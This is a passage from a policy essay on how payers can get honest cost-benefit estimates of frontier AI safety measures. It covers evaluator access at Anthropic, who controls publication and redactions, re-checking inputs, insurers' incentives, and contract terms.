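| Extra tests per year | 50 | 30 | +$1.20 billion |
| Cost per test | $20 million | $10 million | +$0.50 billion |
| Cost of delay per model | $40 million | $20 million | +$1.00 billion |

The developer's team reports a loss of $1.8 billion a year and the philanthropy's team a gain of $2.0 billion. The two inputs that matter most are the number of extra tests and the cost of delay, and an accountant with access to company records could largely settle both. If the accountant arrived at 40 tests and $30 million for delay, the loss would fall to $0.8 billion and the gain to $1.3 billion. The gap would shrink from $3.8 billion to $2.1 billion, even if the teams still disagreed about epidemics.

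The payer should publish both remaining figures and not average them. If the teams expect an average, a team that believes the tests remove 40% of the risk has a reason to write 60% to raise the average. If a referee must instead choose one team's value for each input, exaggeration is risky because the more extreme value is more likely to be rejected.

This design costs about twice as much as one report, and it can miss errors that suit both sponsors or that neither notices. For example, a large developer and a safety philanthropy might both overlook the cost to small companies. A payer also shouldn't expect agreement, since the views of the Forecasting Research Institute's concerned experts and sceptics changed so little.

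### What the analyst may see

The July scaling policy promises formal reviewers a copy of the risk report with almost nothing removed, except where the law or Anthropic's legal rights require removals. At least one reviewer has to see each section. The June framework would also have the law require access to the developer's most capable models and "reasonable responses" to the evaluator's questions.

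Documents can't reveal a problem the developer doesn't know about, such as the unfiltered contractor accounts, so access to the company itself is more useful. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun to receive access like an employee's, meant to close the gap between what evaluators and developers understand. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same systems access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. It therefore has to rely on Anthropic's account of how customers misuse the models.

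Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, which also differ in who controls publication.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Deep access has drawbacks. Evaluators who share an office with the people they assess may come to share their assumptions, though rotating staff every year or so would help. The June framework would also require evaluators to secure what they see according to its sensitivity. That is sensible, but a small university group might not be able to afford it, which would shorten the list of candidates further.

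A payer that cannot demand data can at least have the analyst record what the analyst asked for and what the developer refused. METR has similarly called on developers to allow private interviews with staff and to be open about limits on access.

### What to settle before the work begins

The contract should include a dated plan that specifies the question, the comparator, whose costs count, the time horizon and the source of each main input. If the analyst will survey staff, the plan should include the questionnaire and the criteria for follow-up calls. The payer can dispute any of this, but only before anyone has a result. If the analyst finds a good reason to depart from the plan, the report should give the estimate with and without the change.

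The plan should also specify what triggers a review, a point on which the July scaling policy is weak. It requires a full external review only when Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the public report also omits information that matters for judging the risk. A company that underestimated its model's abilities would therefore not have to undergo the review most likely to catch the mistake. The trust can request a review in other cases, which reduces the problem but still relies on an internal body to act first.

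A fixed rule would avoid this. The June framework would require developers to regularly engage an independent evaluator if they train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. A regulator can check those figures without first deciding how dangerous a model is. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, also lists auditing and embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Both documents come from Anthropic, which the rules would govern and which could probably meet them more easily than a newer rival just above the threshold.

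Under the scaling policy, outside reviewers receive a risk report after the chief executive has approved it and within a week of the board receiving it. They then have 30 days to comment. A review on that schedule comes too late to inform the original decision, though it can embarrass a company into changing course. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the review before the board considers the report.

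### Who can stop or edit publication

Developers have a real reason to want some control over what outside reviewers publish. The computing power behind a model, for instance, can be both a trade secret and evidence about its risk. Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over publication because they feared leaks, according to a Reuters story carried by CNA.

The terms between Anthropic and METR have since improved. In the spring Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of its automated-research argument, and METR wanted developers in future to be able only to redact. By October Anthropic had agreed that it couldn't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can still require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute these publicly without revealing the redacted material.

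SecureBio has less freedom. Its stated policy is to decide for itself whether to publish its reports, but as a first-tier evaluator it needs Anthropic's approval. Those terms also appear to fall short of the scaling policy, which lets formal reviewers publish anything except confidential information. SecureBio is now reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report, and CNA reports that after the review Anthropic will consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish. If a developer decides on a reward after reading the review, the reviewer has an incentive to be agreeable, even if nobody intends that. Anthropic could remove the incentive by publishing the criteria for promotion now, or by having the trust decide.

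Disputes over redactions need a judge. METR assessed Anthropic's redactions to the sabotage report under four headings, including their scope, and under the scaling policy, reviewers are asked whether any redaction hides something material to a disagreement. A payer who expects a serious dispute could go further and name an arbitrator with the right to see the full text. Otherwise the developer has the final say over what readers may see, and the reviewer can only object.

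### Who re-checks a sample

The scaling policy provides for an outside review about once a year, but the review covers only whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, not whether the numbers were right. A payer who wants the numbers checked has to hire a second team, as in Gujarat.

Suppose an estimate uses 50 test results, survey answers and cited figures, and five of them are wrong. A second team that re-checks ten at random has a 69% chance of finding at least one error, and re-checking 20 raises that to 93%. But if a single wrong input causes all the bias, ten random checks have only a 20% chance of finding it. The second team should therefore check the few inputs that could reverse the conclusion, plus a random sample of the rest. The first team shouldn't learn which items are in the sample until it has handed in its work.

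Part of the fee can depend on how closely the two teams' figures match, but only for items both can measure, such as test scores and staff hours.

### Insurers as payers

Unlike most sponsors, an insurer loses money if it understates a risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when this incentive reduces harm and when it fails. Insurers can monitor their customers, charge riskier ones more, and refuse cover to those that ignore safety standards. But insurance can also create moral hazard, because a company that has passed its losses to an insurer has less reason to be careful.

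Suppose an insurer agrees to pay up to $5 billion if a developer's model contributes to an epidemic. It estimates the chance at 0.1% a year, expects to pay out $5 million a year on average, and charges $6 million. If the true chance is 1%, the expected payout is $50 million and the insurer loses $44 million a year on average. The insurer therefore has good reason to pay for an accurate estimate before it sets the price.

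Competition can override that reason. Even at a true risk of 1%, ten years will probably pass without a claim, in which case the careless insurer collects $60 million and looks well run. A careful rival that charged $60 million a year would have lost the customer at the start. Trout's list of documented failures by insurers includes underpricing to win market share and encouraging customers to tick boxes or hide information.

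Because its payout is capped at $5 billion, the insurer has no financial reason to care whether the epidemic causes $5 billion or $800 billion in damage. Its estimate is therefore useful evidence about the probability of a claim but not much help in judging the size of the harm. The developer's incentives have the same flaw, since a company can't lose more than it owns and may expect the government to rescue it.

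Trout concludes that insurance won't do much for frontier AI by default. The article recommends a narrow legal requirement to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual, a single specialised insurer that the major developers own together. It also recommends banning pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they cover, because a captive's estimate would in effect be the developer's own. In a mutual, each developer helps to pay for the others' disasters and so wants their risks assessed honestly, though all of them would benefit from low premiums. A single insurer also has no rival to undercut it, but if outside shareholders owned it, it could overstate risks and overcharge. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an obvious interest in the subject, but discloses that GovAI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative funded the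 research.

A commissioner can ask two or three insurers to quote for the risk without waiting for a law. A premium of $6 million for $5 billion of cover implies a probability of at most about 0.12%, before allowing for the insurer's costs and profit. A quote is useful only if the insurer would honour it, because an insurer that merely offers an opinion risks nothing. If every insurer refuses to quote, that suggests they find the risk too uncertain to price, which is a reason to doubt the precision of a sponsored report that gives it to two decimal places.

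### Terms to write into the contract

| Term | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| A body independent of the payer draws the analyst at random from a list of qualified groups | The payer hires someone whose answer it can guess |
| The fee is fixed, and the payer makes no decision on further work or access until the report is out | The analyst softens a finding to keep the client |
| The report lists every request for data that the developer refused | The developer supplies only favourable evidence |
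| Both sides sign a dated plan, and the report shows the effect of any departure from it | Someone moves a threshold or re-questions only unwelcome respondents |
| The payer comments on the draft once, in writing, and the analyst publishes the comments | Private pressure changes an input or a headline |
| The payer can redact only listed kinds of information, and an arbitrator settles disputes | "Confidential" comes to mean "embarrassing" |
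| The payer announces the project at the start, and the analyst may publish after a set date | An unwelcome estimate disappears |
| The analyst releases the model file, and a second team re-checks the decisive inputs and a random sample of the rest | Wrong or invented figures survive because nobody looks |

A foundation spending $50,000 on a short report can't afford an arbitrator or a second team. But the announcement, the dated plan, the published comments and the right to publish cost almost nothing, so a small budget doesn't justify refusing them.
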